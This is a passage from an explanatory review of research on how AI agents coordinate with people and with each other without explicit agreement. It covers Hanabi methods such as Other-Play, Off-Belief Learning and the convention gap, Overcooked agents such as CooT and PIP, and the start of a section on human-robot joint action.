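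*Reference games* come closer to that. One player describes an unfamiliar picture so that another can pick it out from a set. Pairs of people who keep playing usually settle on their own short name for it, an agreement psychologists call a *conceptual pact*. According to *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents based on language models that can process images succeed in such games without forming pacts with their partners. So they can identify the right picture without doing what Stolk and colleagues consider central to mutual understanding. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that language models form conventions, as people do, but that models and people don't form them with each other. Aharon and colleagues found a similar divide in focal-point games.

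## Reading more into a hint than it says: Hanabi

In the Tacit Communication Game, players have no code and must invent their signals. *Hanabi*, a 2010 cooperative card game by Antoine Bauza, gives players a code of ten words: the names of five colors and the numbers 1 to 5. Hints are also scarce, so good players learn to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

The deck has 50 cards. Each color has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so she sees her partner's cards but not her own. Together they try to build one stack per color, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

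- She plays one of her own cards. If it doesn't continue its stack, the pair loses one of three lives, and losing the third ends the game.
- She discards a card, which earns back one hint.
- She gives a hint by naming a color or a number and pointing to all her partner's cards that match. The pair starts with eight hints.

The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the strict rules, losing the third life reduces the score to zero, but many researchers let players keep their points.

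A pair that plays all 25 cards can give at most 30 hints, but naming each card's color and number separately would take 50. One hint can cover several cards, and a player can often play a card safely without knowing everything about it. Still, it makes sense to ask why a partner used a hint on this card at this moment. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a partner who says that a card is green. Literally, the hint gives only the card's color, but if the pair name a color only when the card is playable, it also means "play this card".

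### Conventions that only copies share

It doesn't matter which convention a pair uses, as long as both players use the same one. This is a problem for agents that learn by self-play, and *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a game about ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players have no labels or positions to tell the nine apart.

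In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1 point. Its copy pulls the same lever, so the pair gets the full point every time. But a separately trained agent may have settled on any of the nine, so the two match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. They would do much better with the tenth lever, which is the only one that both can single out. Self-play never chooses it, because 1 point is better than 0.9 for a pair of copies. (The dull industrial town among the beach resorts stood out in the same way.)

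The five colors in Hanabi are like the nine equal levers, because swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game effectively the same. Hu and colleagues found an agent that named one color to mean "discard your first card", while another agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained by this method averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported that separately trained agents scored little more than zero together. Self-play causes similar problems when agents work with people in a cooking game.

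### Other-Play: changing the labels

*Other-Play* is a change to self-play that makes such private meanings useless. In every training game, the program shuffles the color names separately for each agent, so a card that one agent sees as blue may look red to its partner. If an agent used "blue" to mean "discard your first card", its partner would see a different color each time and could never learn the meaning.

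Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the players follow the strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play tries to maximise J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play tries to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. In the lever game, relabelling mixes up the nine equal levers but leaves the tenth alone, so Other-Play chooses the tenth.

Hu and colleagues combined Other-Play with an extra training task, in which agents predict whether each of their own cards is playable, safe to discard or neither known to be. They trained 12 agents by each method:

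| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores hardly differ, so they can't be used to predict how well an agent will play with a stranger. The prediction task alone also raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play alone did, perhaps because it pushes agents towards what the hints literally establish.

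Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They did clearly better with the Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points rather than 9.15 and losing all three lives in 45% of games rather than 85%. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of its own kind, so a good cross-play score did not guarantee that people could play well with it.

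### Off-Belief Learning: literal first

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One of its agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colors are named.

*Off-Belief Learning* instead controls how much an agent reads into its partner's actions. During training, the agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed strategy, π₀, had chosen them, but expects both players to follow the strategy it is learning, π₁, from now on. At level 1, π₀ chooses moves at random.

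In an example with invented numbers, Ana's partner tells her that a card is green, and from the cards she can see, a green card has a 25% chance of being playable. At level 1, she assumes a random partner, who would be just as likely to give this hint whether or not the card was playable, so by Bayes' rule her estimate stays at 25%. At level 2, π₀ is the level-1 strategy, in which players try to give useful hints. Suppose a level-1 partner would give this hint 60% of the time if the card were playable and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her estimate then rises to (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75), or about 67%. At level 3, she interprets hints as if they came from a level-2 partner, and so on.

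The Off-Belief agent learns to give hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the information from then on. Training an agent to play with a random partner would be simpler, but the agent would never learn to give hints, since a random partner wouldn't use them.

Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to only one π₁, once the amount of randomness in the agent's choices is fixed. In principle, agents trained separately will therefore end up with the same strategy, even if nobody tells them which colors are interchangeable. In Hanabi, level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play, so literal hints and good planning are enough to earn more than four fifths of the available points.

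Such agents can fail because their partner may well use special conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that methods designed to avoid these conventions fail with partners who rely on them. If Ana's partner says "green" to mean "play this card", a level-1 agent in her place will leave the card in its hand.

### The convention gap

How much do people actually read into hints? Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure this by calculating how often a player's cards *should* fail if the hints meant only what they literally said:

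convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate

Their worked example is a card that hints have narrowed down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player counts the copies that she can't see:

| Possible card | Unseen copies | Playable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 of each | No |
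| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

There are eight unseen copies, of which five would fail, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players who risked such cards failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points. (The calculation is this simple because there are no hints about the player's other cards. In general, the program has to consider the whole hand together.)

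Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its color or number meets this condition. One who prefers to point out playable cards does not.
- The player uses only what she has seen in the game, and not, for example, a tip in a chat window.

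As a check, they simulated partners that meet the conditions and found a gap of −0.01 points over about two million plays. They then applied the measure to three sets of two-player games. The games between people came from the website hanab.live. The games between people and AI came from a 2017 study by Markus Eger and colleagues, and the measure covers only the people's plays in them. The games between AIs were simulated with seven rule-based agents.

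| Players | Literal chance of failure | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

If hints are taken literally, the cards that human pairs played had an almost one in three chance of failing, but about one in twenty failed. The AI pairs mostly played cards that could not fail, so the gap between literal risk and actual failure rate had to be zero for those cards. On plays with some literal risk, the gaps were +45.2, +25.2 and −3.5 points.

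A positive gap can arise even if the players share no convention and the person who plays the card understands nothing. If the partner points out only playable cards, someone who blindly plays every hinted card will do better than the literal calculation predicts. A simple program that did this reached a gap of +15.5 points. But people in human pairs often passed over the card that was safest by the literal calculation. The card they chose failed 5.3% of the time, while the one they passed over would have failed 15.6% of the time. Players seem to have known something about their cards that was not in the literal hints.

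The gap for people with AI partners also depended heavily on which AI they played with. *Intentional* chose each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. *Full* did the same and also interpreted the person's hints as requests to play or discard. *Outer* gave information that the person lacked, without accounting for how the person would interpret it.

| AI partner | Literal chance of failure | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
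|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took about the same literal risks with all three, although they should have been more careful with Outer. They seem to have read more intention into Outer's hints than was there. But half of the participants played at most two games, so most had little chance to learn what their partner was like. The difference between Outer and the others also appeared among people who had played with both kinds of partner.

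The gap also grew steadily over five levels of Off-Belief agents, each playing with a copy of itself:

| Level | Literal chance of failure | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher levels took more literal risks and usually succeeded, so large gaps aren't unique to people. A large gap in self-play also doesn't mean that an agent would understand a stranger, since private conventions would produce the same kind of gap.

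The difference between +26.2 for human pairs and +16.4 for people with AI needs some caution. The players on hanab.live are mostly enthusiasts whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, and they weren't the people who played with the AI. Two of the 228 participants in the AI games made 53% of the human plays. When each participant is weighted equally, the gap is +14.6 points. The AI partners and the agents in the AI pairs all follow hand-written rules about a decade old, so the −0.6 isn't typical of AI in general.

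### A hint about one card that means another

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) sorted the plays by situation to find out what people read into hints that the Off-Belief agents don't.

About three quarters of the level-5 agents' gap came from playing a card immediately after a partner named its color. A color hint doesn't reveal the card's number, so such a card had a 41.1% literal chance of failure, but it failed only 0.8% of the time. The agents had in effect learned that a color hint means "play this". When the researchers forbade them to play these cards at once, the agents often played them a turn later, and their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. People's gap in the same situation was almost the same as the agents', at about 41 points.

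The human advantage came mainly from using hints about one card to convey information about another. Players call one such convention a *finesse*. Suppose every stack has reached 1, and Ben tells Ana that one of her cards is a 3, which she can't play yet. If they have agreed that such a hint calls for a play, she can infer that the missing 2 is in an agreed position in her hand, such as the newest card, and play that card without a direct hint about it.

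People sometimes played an unhinted card right after a color hint about a different card. Based on the literal information alone, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. The level-5 agents almost never made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents trained in this way may be unable to learn them, since each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. If no lower level uses a hint about one card to point to another, the next level has no examples of this use to learn from.

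But most of these people had presumably learned the finesse from their community's guide. It doesn't follow that two beginners would come up with it, or that the agents couldn't use it if somebody taught them. The convention gap also doesn't measure skill, since the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points in self-play, compared with 18.52 for the human pairs.

### Stand-ins for human partners

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial stand-ins trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The stand-ins first learned to imitate the players' moves, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation. Without the penalty, they could have drifted towards private conventions.

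Anyone can enter an agent in the challenge, which consists of 1,000 games with the stand-ins. Entrants must register the experiment in advance. They never get the stand-ins themselves, so they can't train an agent to exploit the stand-ins' quirks, but they can train it on 3,079 published human games. In an optional second part, the agent predicts the next move in human games it hasn't seen. Dizdarević and colleagues also tried existing methods, including Off-Belief Learning and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that these still have considerable difficulty coordinating with human-like partners.

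A high score would show that an agent fits the conventions of one community, not people in general. The challenge's stand-ins may not fully represent even that community. Fukushima and Puphal found that imitations of human players kept the conventions that people share with Off-Belief agents but lost the specifically human ones. If the same is true of the stand-ins, an agent could score very well without understanding a finesse.

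People who know many conventions don't necessarily do well with strangers either. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents built on human data scored higher with a varied group of unfamiliar partners than players with more than 500 hours of experience. The experienced players had a clear lead only when paired with other experts, though each group played few games.

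Scores also don't measure how people feel about a partner. Ho Chit Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people preferred rule-based agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning, even though they scored about equally well with both. The finding is old, so we can't infer much from it about today's agents, but a team that will play more than once has reason to care how players feel about their partners.

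### Language models at the table

Language models have presumably read about Hanabi's conventions, so they don't need to develop their own through self-play. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, each playing in teams of five copies of itself. On a 100-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 did best with 30.00, followed by GPT-4.1 with 28.56. Both scores correspond to between seven and eight cards out of 25.

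For every hint, Liang and colleagues also had the model giving it write down its reason and how it expected its partner to interpret the hint, and had the partner write down what it took the hint to mean. Another language model then judged how well these statements matched. The models were fairly good at recognizing the reason for a hint (DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 out of 100) but worse at predicting their partner's interpretation (68). Recognizing the reason also correlated more strongly with game scores (0.76 compared with 0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation, but a more capable model may simply be better at both the game and the questions.

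Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies, with 10 games for each team size. They varied how much help the models got:

- *Watson* gives the state of the game and what the hints have directly told each player.
- *Sherlock* adds a list of everything each card could still be, some advice on strategy, and an instruction to calculate probabilities step by step.
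- *Mycroft* leaves out the list. The model has to keep notes on what each player knows and update them from turn to turn.

Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13 out of 25 even with Watson, and other models scored below 10. DeepSeek-R1 was in the higher group and scored well above its result in the test by Liang and colleagues, so the setup matters a lot. With Sherlock, the best models averaged about 15 to 18, but most of the models without long reasoning did worse with Sherlock's additional help.

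When four of the best models had to keep their own notes, their scores fell by between 1.2 points (o3) and about 3.7 points (o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some of what looks like poor understanding of a partner may therefore be a failure to keep track of the game. Experienced people score roughly 18 to 23, and agents built for Hanabi often score more. A lack of conventions can't explain the whole difference between these scores and the models', since level-1 Off-Belief agents get almost 21 points in the two-player game with hardly any conventions. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better.

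Ramesh and colleagues also mixed one Grok-3-mini with one to four copies of the weaker o4-mini. The mixed teams scored between the two kinds of single-model team, and in the five-player game the single Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points. Scores did not collapse as they had after ordinary self-play, from 23.97 to 2.52. Perhaps the two models had learned similar conventions from text, or used so few that there was little to misunderstand. A test with one pair of models can't distinguish these explanations.

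Training can make a small model much better at Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on ratings of possible moves, and its score with Sherlock rose by 156%, to about three points below o4-mini's. The model also improved at a game it hadn't trained on, in which ten players each propose a number and the group must hit a hidden total. The players learn only whether their sum was too high or too low. The model won about 72% of these games, up from 61% before training.

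### Learning a convention with a person

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning are designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. An artificial partner could also build conventions with the person it is playing with, as people do in reference games with pictures. Ordinary multimodal models, however, tend to keep describing a picture at length even when the listener already knows it.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave more like people here. A speaker model and a listener model played simulated reference games with four pictures. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and the training favored the shortest one that led to a correct guess over longer or failed ones. The training required no new conversations between people.

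The trained speakers then played with human listeners, and each picture came up five times. With photographs, messages became 41% shorter over the game, while success rose by 16%. With *tangrams*, abstract figures made of geometric shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end, listeners also responded faster to these speakers than to speakers without this training, so getting used to the pictures doesn't fully explain the improvement.

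Rewarding success alone made messages 7% longer over the game, and rewarding brevity alone made them harder to understand. The speaker needed both rewards to learn which words it could leave out. In one game it stopped mentioning kites, which appeared in two of the pictures and so didn't help tell those two apart.

These conventions are easier to establish than a finesse because they consist of words. "Kites" means something even to a listener who has never met the speaker, so the pair only has to agree on which familiar words are enough. The listener also sees the right picture after every guess, whereas a Hanabi player who misses a finesse may never learn there was one.

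## Sharing work without discussing it: Overcooked

Hanabi players take turns and see every move, but two people cooking together act at the same time, often with their backs to each other. They rarely agree beforehand on who will chop, watch the stove or step aside when they meet.

Team researchers call this *implicit coordination*. Ramón Rico and colleagues (2008) described it as anticipating what teammates need and adjusting to it. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty measured anticipation by comparing how much information team members offer with how much they request. If a nurse tells a surgeon the patient's blood pressure eight times and the surgeon has to ask for it twice, the ratio is 4. A high ratio suggests that people notice what a colleague needs before the colleague asks. The measure only counts what people say, so it doesn't work for a team that works in silence.

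People can anticipate each other more easily when they have a *shared mental model*, a common picture of the tasks, roles and strategy. According to the review in *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025), teams whose members depend closely on each other's work gain more from sharing intentions and goals than from sharing facts about their surroundings.

### How people divide a kitchen

The same paper reports an experiment with *Cooperative Cuisine*, a simulated kitchen built by researchers at Bielefeld University. Fifteen pairs prepared meals in four kitchens, for five minutes each. The partners sat in separate rooms and could talk freely over headsets, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can coordinate when they aren't allowed to talk.

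The researchers calculated three scores from the game logs:

- *Intertwinement* measures how evenly two people share the steps of a dish. For each dish, it doubles the share of steps done by whoever did less, and then it averages over all dishes. If one person does three steps of a soup and the other does two, that soup scores 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. A dish that one person makes alone scores 0.
- *Fluidity* measures how often something changes hands. If Ana, Ana, Ben, Ben and Ana use a cutting board in that order, it changes hands twice out of four possible times, so its fluidity is 0.5.
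- *Pattern dynamics* compares two ways of dividing the work, by dish and by equipment. It takes the average fluidity for each and keeps the lower one. A score near 0 means that the pair stuck to one of the two divisions.

Average intertwinement was above two thirds, so partners mostly worked on the same dishes. In the first three kitchens, the average pair didn't stick to a single division of work. Changing it often didn't guarantee a high score. In the first kitchen, two pairs with pattern dynamics of 0.03 and 0.05 earned 25 and 85 points, and two pairs with 0.28 and 0.29 earned 35 and 95. The five best pairs earned more than 180 points each, with pattern dynamics between 0.18 and 0.31.

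Individual games show how the changes came about. In one pair, each player started by cooking a different soup. After about a minute, they realized that their orders were going to expire and agreed aloud that one would supply ingredients and the other would chop. The fluidity of the cutting boards then fell from 0.54 to 0.07, and the fluidity of the two soups rose from 0 to about 0.4. After a failed delivery, another pair briefly swapped places at the stove and the cutting board, discussing the swap in a few words. They made their later changes without speaking. For example, when one player walked into the other's area and took some onions, the other responded by going to the cutting board.

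The second kitchen had a narrow gap that only one person could pass through at a time. In one game both players headed for it at once, and within two seconds, without speaking, one moved aside and the other walked through. In the third kitchen, a circular corridor where nobody could overtake, one pair agreed always to walk counterclockwise and earned 120 points. Another pair ended up with one player working on the left half and the other on the right, without ever discussing it, and earned 140.

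The Bielefeld researchers conclude, from their impression of the games, that people coordinate with remarkably little explicit communication, but they had not finished analyzing the speech. Pairs also talked in more depth between rounds, which may explain some of the silence during play. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated their own ability to anticipate their partner at 1.74 on average, and their partner's ability to anticipate them at 1.32.

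### Excellent with copies, poor with people

Cooperative Cuisine is based on *Overcooked*, a 2016 video game about cooking under time pressure. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simpler version as a test of coordination, and most research on artificial agents in Overcooked uses that version. Two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other. In others the difficulty is strategic. For example, each cook may be able to reach only some of what they need to make a soup.

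At the time, self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, but Carroll and colleagues explain why this success might not carry over to cooperation. An agent that expects perfect play from its opponent can only gain when the opponent makes a mistake. In their illustration, it expects 3 points and gets 7. But if the agent expects perfect play from a partner, it can lose badly. It chooses the option that needs the partner's help, expecting 8 points, and gets 1 when the partner does something else.

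To build agents that expect human behavior, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a simple program to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this imitator as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play and by *population-based training*, in which a group of agents play with each other and copies of the best replace the worst.

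Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The self-play agents had excellent scores with their copies, but they had also learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would move in only one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

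The differences were smaller with people than with a second imitator that stood in for a person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do. The imitator used in training also acted more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent training with it met a wider range of situations. They considered whether this, rather than the imitator's similarity to people, explained why it had helped. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should then have helped too, and it hadn't, but they couldn't rule it out.

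### What an agent can assume about a stranger

Much of the later work relies on that wider range of situations. *Fictitious Co-Play*, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent without recordings of people. It runs self-play several times from different starting points and saves each agent at the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then practices with all of these partners, from beginners to experts. This prepares it for a stranger who resembles one of them. But if all the partners always use the top pot, the new agent will never learn to work with somebody who prefers the bottom one.

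*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that generates new partners instead of only reusing saved ones. One network compresses a recording of a partner's play into a short list of numbers that represents their style. Another network turns such a list back into behavior. Drawing random lists gives an endless supply of partners, including many in between the recorded ones. GOAT, a newer variant, searches for the lists that produce the most difficult partners for the agent. To avoid counting incompetent partners as difficult, it looks for those who do well with copies of themselves but badly with the agent. Both methods assume that a stranger's style lies within the range of the recordings.

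*Cross-Environment Cooperation*, from 2025, varies the kitchen during training. An agent that trains in one kitchen can get by with a habit that works only there, such as always walking clockwise, but an agent that trains in a large number of them needs habits that work almost anywhere, such as keeping out of a busy partner's way. Carroll and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2019, hoping that such agents would have to learn the same habits as people. This assumes that strangers also follow the habits that work in many kitchens.

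An agent can also try to learn about its partner as they play. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained 36 partners with hidden preferences, such as a strong dislike of picking up dishes. For each partner, they also trained a second agent to play with it as well as possible. CooT then learned to predict what the second agent would do next, given five earlier games with the same partner. With a new partner, CooT starts with no earlier games and adds each new one as they play. Only its record of recent games changes; its internal settings stay the same.

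In tests with unfamiliar artificial partners, CooT averaged 68.8 points over five kitchens. HSP, the best rival that kept no record of earlier games, averaged 56.2, although it had trained with the same kind of partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen with several recipes, where the partner's preferences matter more, CooT scored 46.0 and HSP 29.4. HSP was slightly ahead in a kitchen where the cooks can work fairly independently. CooT improved over roughly the first 15 games with a partner, a long time for two people who have just met. It also assumes that the partner stays much the same, and it did worse when it kept more than five games, apparently because the older ones were out of date.

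Language models have also been used in these kitchens. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* describes a 2024 agent by Ying and colleagues that infers what its partner has in mind, decides when to ask or tell the partner something, and uses a language model to phrase the message. Participants rated it as more communicative and helpful than other agents. However, an agent that speaks avoids much of the difficulty of coordinating silently. A silent language model would have to keep up with the pace of the game, and the computer-use agents that played The Mind in real time were much slower than people.

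### Predicting a partner who is out of sight

In most of these experiments, the agent sees the whole kitchen at all times. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied The Mind) limits each cook's view to an area of seven by seven squares, so its agent, PIP, has to work out where its partner has gone and what its partner is doing.

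PIP uses generated partners, as GAMMA does, but changes how it learns their styles. Two partners who behave differently can look the same to someone who sees only part of what they do. During training, PIP therefore gives a "teacher" network everything that either player can see, and trains a "student" network to match the teacher's description of the partner's style using only one player's view.

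PIP also maintains two kinds of belief about its partner:

- The *location belief* gives a probability for each small block of the kitchen, for the present and for several moments up to 20 steps ahead.
- The *behavioral belief* predicts the partner's next few actions and its general tendencies.

PIP corrects these beliefs during training using the partner's true positions and actions, but during play it has only its own view and its memory of the game so far.

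Yang and colleagues tested PIP in a burrito kitchen with 12 partners it had not played with before. Each had learned to favor or avoid particular jobs, such as washing plates or delivering food. Here are the average scores over ten games with each partner. ERS is a method related to Other-Play, which removes private conventions by relabelling.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | ERS | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
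|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 141.6 | 101.0 | 163.3 | 165.5 | 249.0 |
| Hallway | 57.1 | 36.6 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 |
| Ring | 48.3 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 77.3 | 125.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 21.9 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 25.4 |

PIP's largest relative lead is in the Ring, where it scored 63% more than GOAT. Yang and colleagues point out that a partner in a narrow loop can only go two ways, so its position is easier to predict. In Forced Coordination, PIP is 1.4 points ahead of ERS, with standard errors of 8.9 for PIP and 4.3 for ERS, so this is no evidence that PIP is better there.

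They also ran a trial with 66 people, who had the same restricted view. Each person played one two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |
| People who liked it best | 10 | 8 | 48 |
| Rating for predictability | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
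| Rating for adaptability | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.89 |
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

PIP's advantages over both alternatives are large and statistically significant. Encouragingly, they hold with people, even though PIP was trained without any human play.

### Adapting or tolerating

A high score doesn't show that an agent understood its partner. The agent may have learned to do most of the work itself, keep out of the way and keep going regardless of what the partner does. Such an agent *tolerates* its partner without *adapting*, which would mean acting differently with each partner in response to their differences.

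The four burrito kitchens give some reason to take this seriously. One cook can make a burrito alone in Open, Ring and Hallway, but not in Forced Coordination, where each cook has access to different objects. PIP's lead disappears in Forced Coordination, the one kitchen where a cook can't work around its partner. Another possible explanation is that the partner avoids a job only it can do, in which case even a perfect prediction of its behavior wouldn't get the burrito made. PIP also did best in a mining game where gold, the most valuable ore, gives a reward only if both players mine it within three steps of each other. But players can also mine iron alone, so the total score doesn't show how much of PIP's lead came from mining gold together.

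Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether PIP uses its beliefs. They switched off the signal that carries the beliefs to the part of the program that chooses actions, and left everything else as it was. PIP's choices changed most after the partner had gone out of sight, and its scores fell furthest with the partners it saw least. A purely tolerant agent would have no use for information about where its partner is. However, PIP had learned to act with this signal, so removing it could also have disrupted PIP in ways unrelated to the partner. Replacing PIP's beliefs about its current partner with beliefs from a game with a different partner would be more informative.

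Predicting a partner doesn't automatically help, either. When the researchers also trained GAMMA to predict its partner's position and current action, its score in the Open kitchen fell from 163.3 to 88.7. Similarly, some language models can identify what a character knows but fail to use that information when predicting the character's behavior.

Wang and colleagues ran the partner-switching test on CooT, which played several games with one partner before suddenly getting another with different preferences. CooT took between one and six games, 3.7 on average, to play as well as it normally did with the new partner. The slow recoveries are weak evidence of flexibility, because CooT's record holds only five games. After five games with the new partner, none from the old one remain, whether or not CooT detected the change. In three of the six switches, it recovered within two games, while most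 of its record still came from the old partner. That could be flexibility, or the old way of playing may have suited the new partner.

To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could give CooT the record of a different partner's games while keeping its actual partner the same. If CooT adapts to its partner, its score should drop until the misleading record is gone. If it merely plays in a way that works with many partners, the swap should make no difference.

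Wang and colleagues also compare each agent's score with that of a specialist trained for the same partner. CooT reached 57% of the specialist's score on average, compared with 44% for HSP. It reached 96% in one kitchen but only 30% in another, so there is still a lot about these partners that it doesn't exploit. It would be useful to add each agent's score with a partner who stands still in a corner. This would show how much the agent can do alone, and only the points above that level could come from cooperation.

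### When scores and ratings disagree

Wang and colleagues had 36 people play eight rounds in a row with each of four agents, all in the simple ring-shaped kitchen. BC imitates the specialists' play without using earlier games. MEP trains with as varied a set of partners as possible. The first column shows how the agents had done with artificial partners in the same kitchen.

| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | Chosen as best |
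|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| BC | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

HSP had the highest average with artificial partners and the lowest with people. The differences among the top three with artificial partners are small enough to be due to chance, but a researcher relying on those averages would have been unlikely to pick CooT as the best partner for people.

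People also scored about ten points more with BC than with HSP, yet rated BC lower for collaboration and adaptivity. In the trial of PIP, people scored slightly higher with GOAT than with GAMMA but rated GOAT lower on all six scales. Neither research group reports testing these comparisons, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the earlier finding that people preferred some Hanabi agents to others that scored about the same.

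The score counts only the soups a pair delivers, so it doesn't show how much the person had to work around the agent. Someone who keeps stepping aside for an agent that never gives way may score well and still find it a bad partner. People's ratings of the agent can reflect this, but they are a poor test of whether it adapts. An agent with fixed habits may seem adaptive to a person whose habits happen to match, and people may rate any partner higher after a successful game.

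The game logs could show who adapted. With eight rounds per agent, a researcher can compare the person's routes and jobs in the first two rounds with those in the last two, and do the same for the agent. If the score went up and only the person's behavior changed, the person learned to work with the agent. The fluidity measure from Cooperative Cuisine would also help, since it shows whether the agent takes over jobs that the person has just dropped.

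## Carrying and handing over: people and robots

Two people carrying a sofa can feel each other pull, see where the other is looking, and notice a change of grip before anything moves, whereas a partner in Overcooked is only a figure on a screen. The carriers need clues like these because talking is often too slow.

In a review also called *Joint Action*, Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) discuss these clues using the running example of people carrying a sofa. If a dog is lying in the way, both carriers know from a shared glance that they have both noticed it. Pairs who searched for something together were also faster when each received information about where the other was looking, through vision, sound or touch.

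People also tend to look at an object before they reach for it. In *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions*, a leader rearranged objects and a follower then used other objects to restore the earlier layout. Leaders looked at the relevant objects earlier and more often than followers did. The leaders' gaze preceded the followers' actions as well as their own, so an attentive follower could in principle have used it to predict what both of them would do next.

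People can also predict a movement from the way it starts. Expert soccer players are better than novices at telling from a kicker's body where the ball will go. One explanation is that watching an action activates the watcher's own plan for doing it, which lets them predict how the action will continue. If that is right, people can predict each other partly because they have similar bodies and similar practice. They have much less basis for predicting the movements of a robot arm with unfamiliar joints.

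### Feeling a partner through the object

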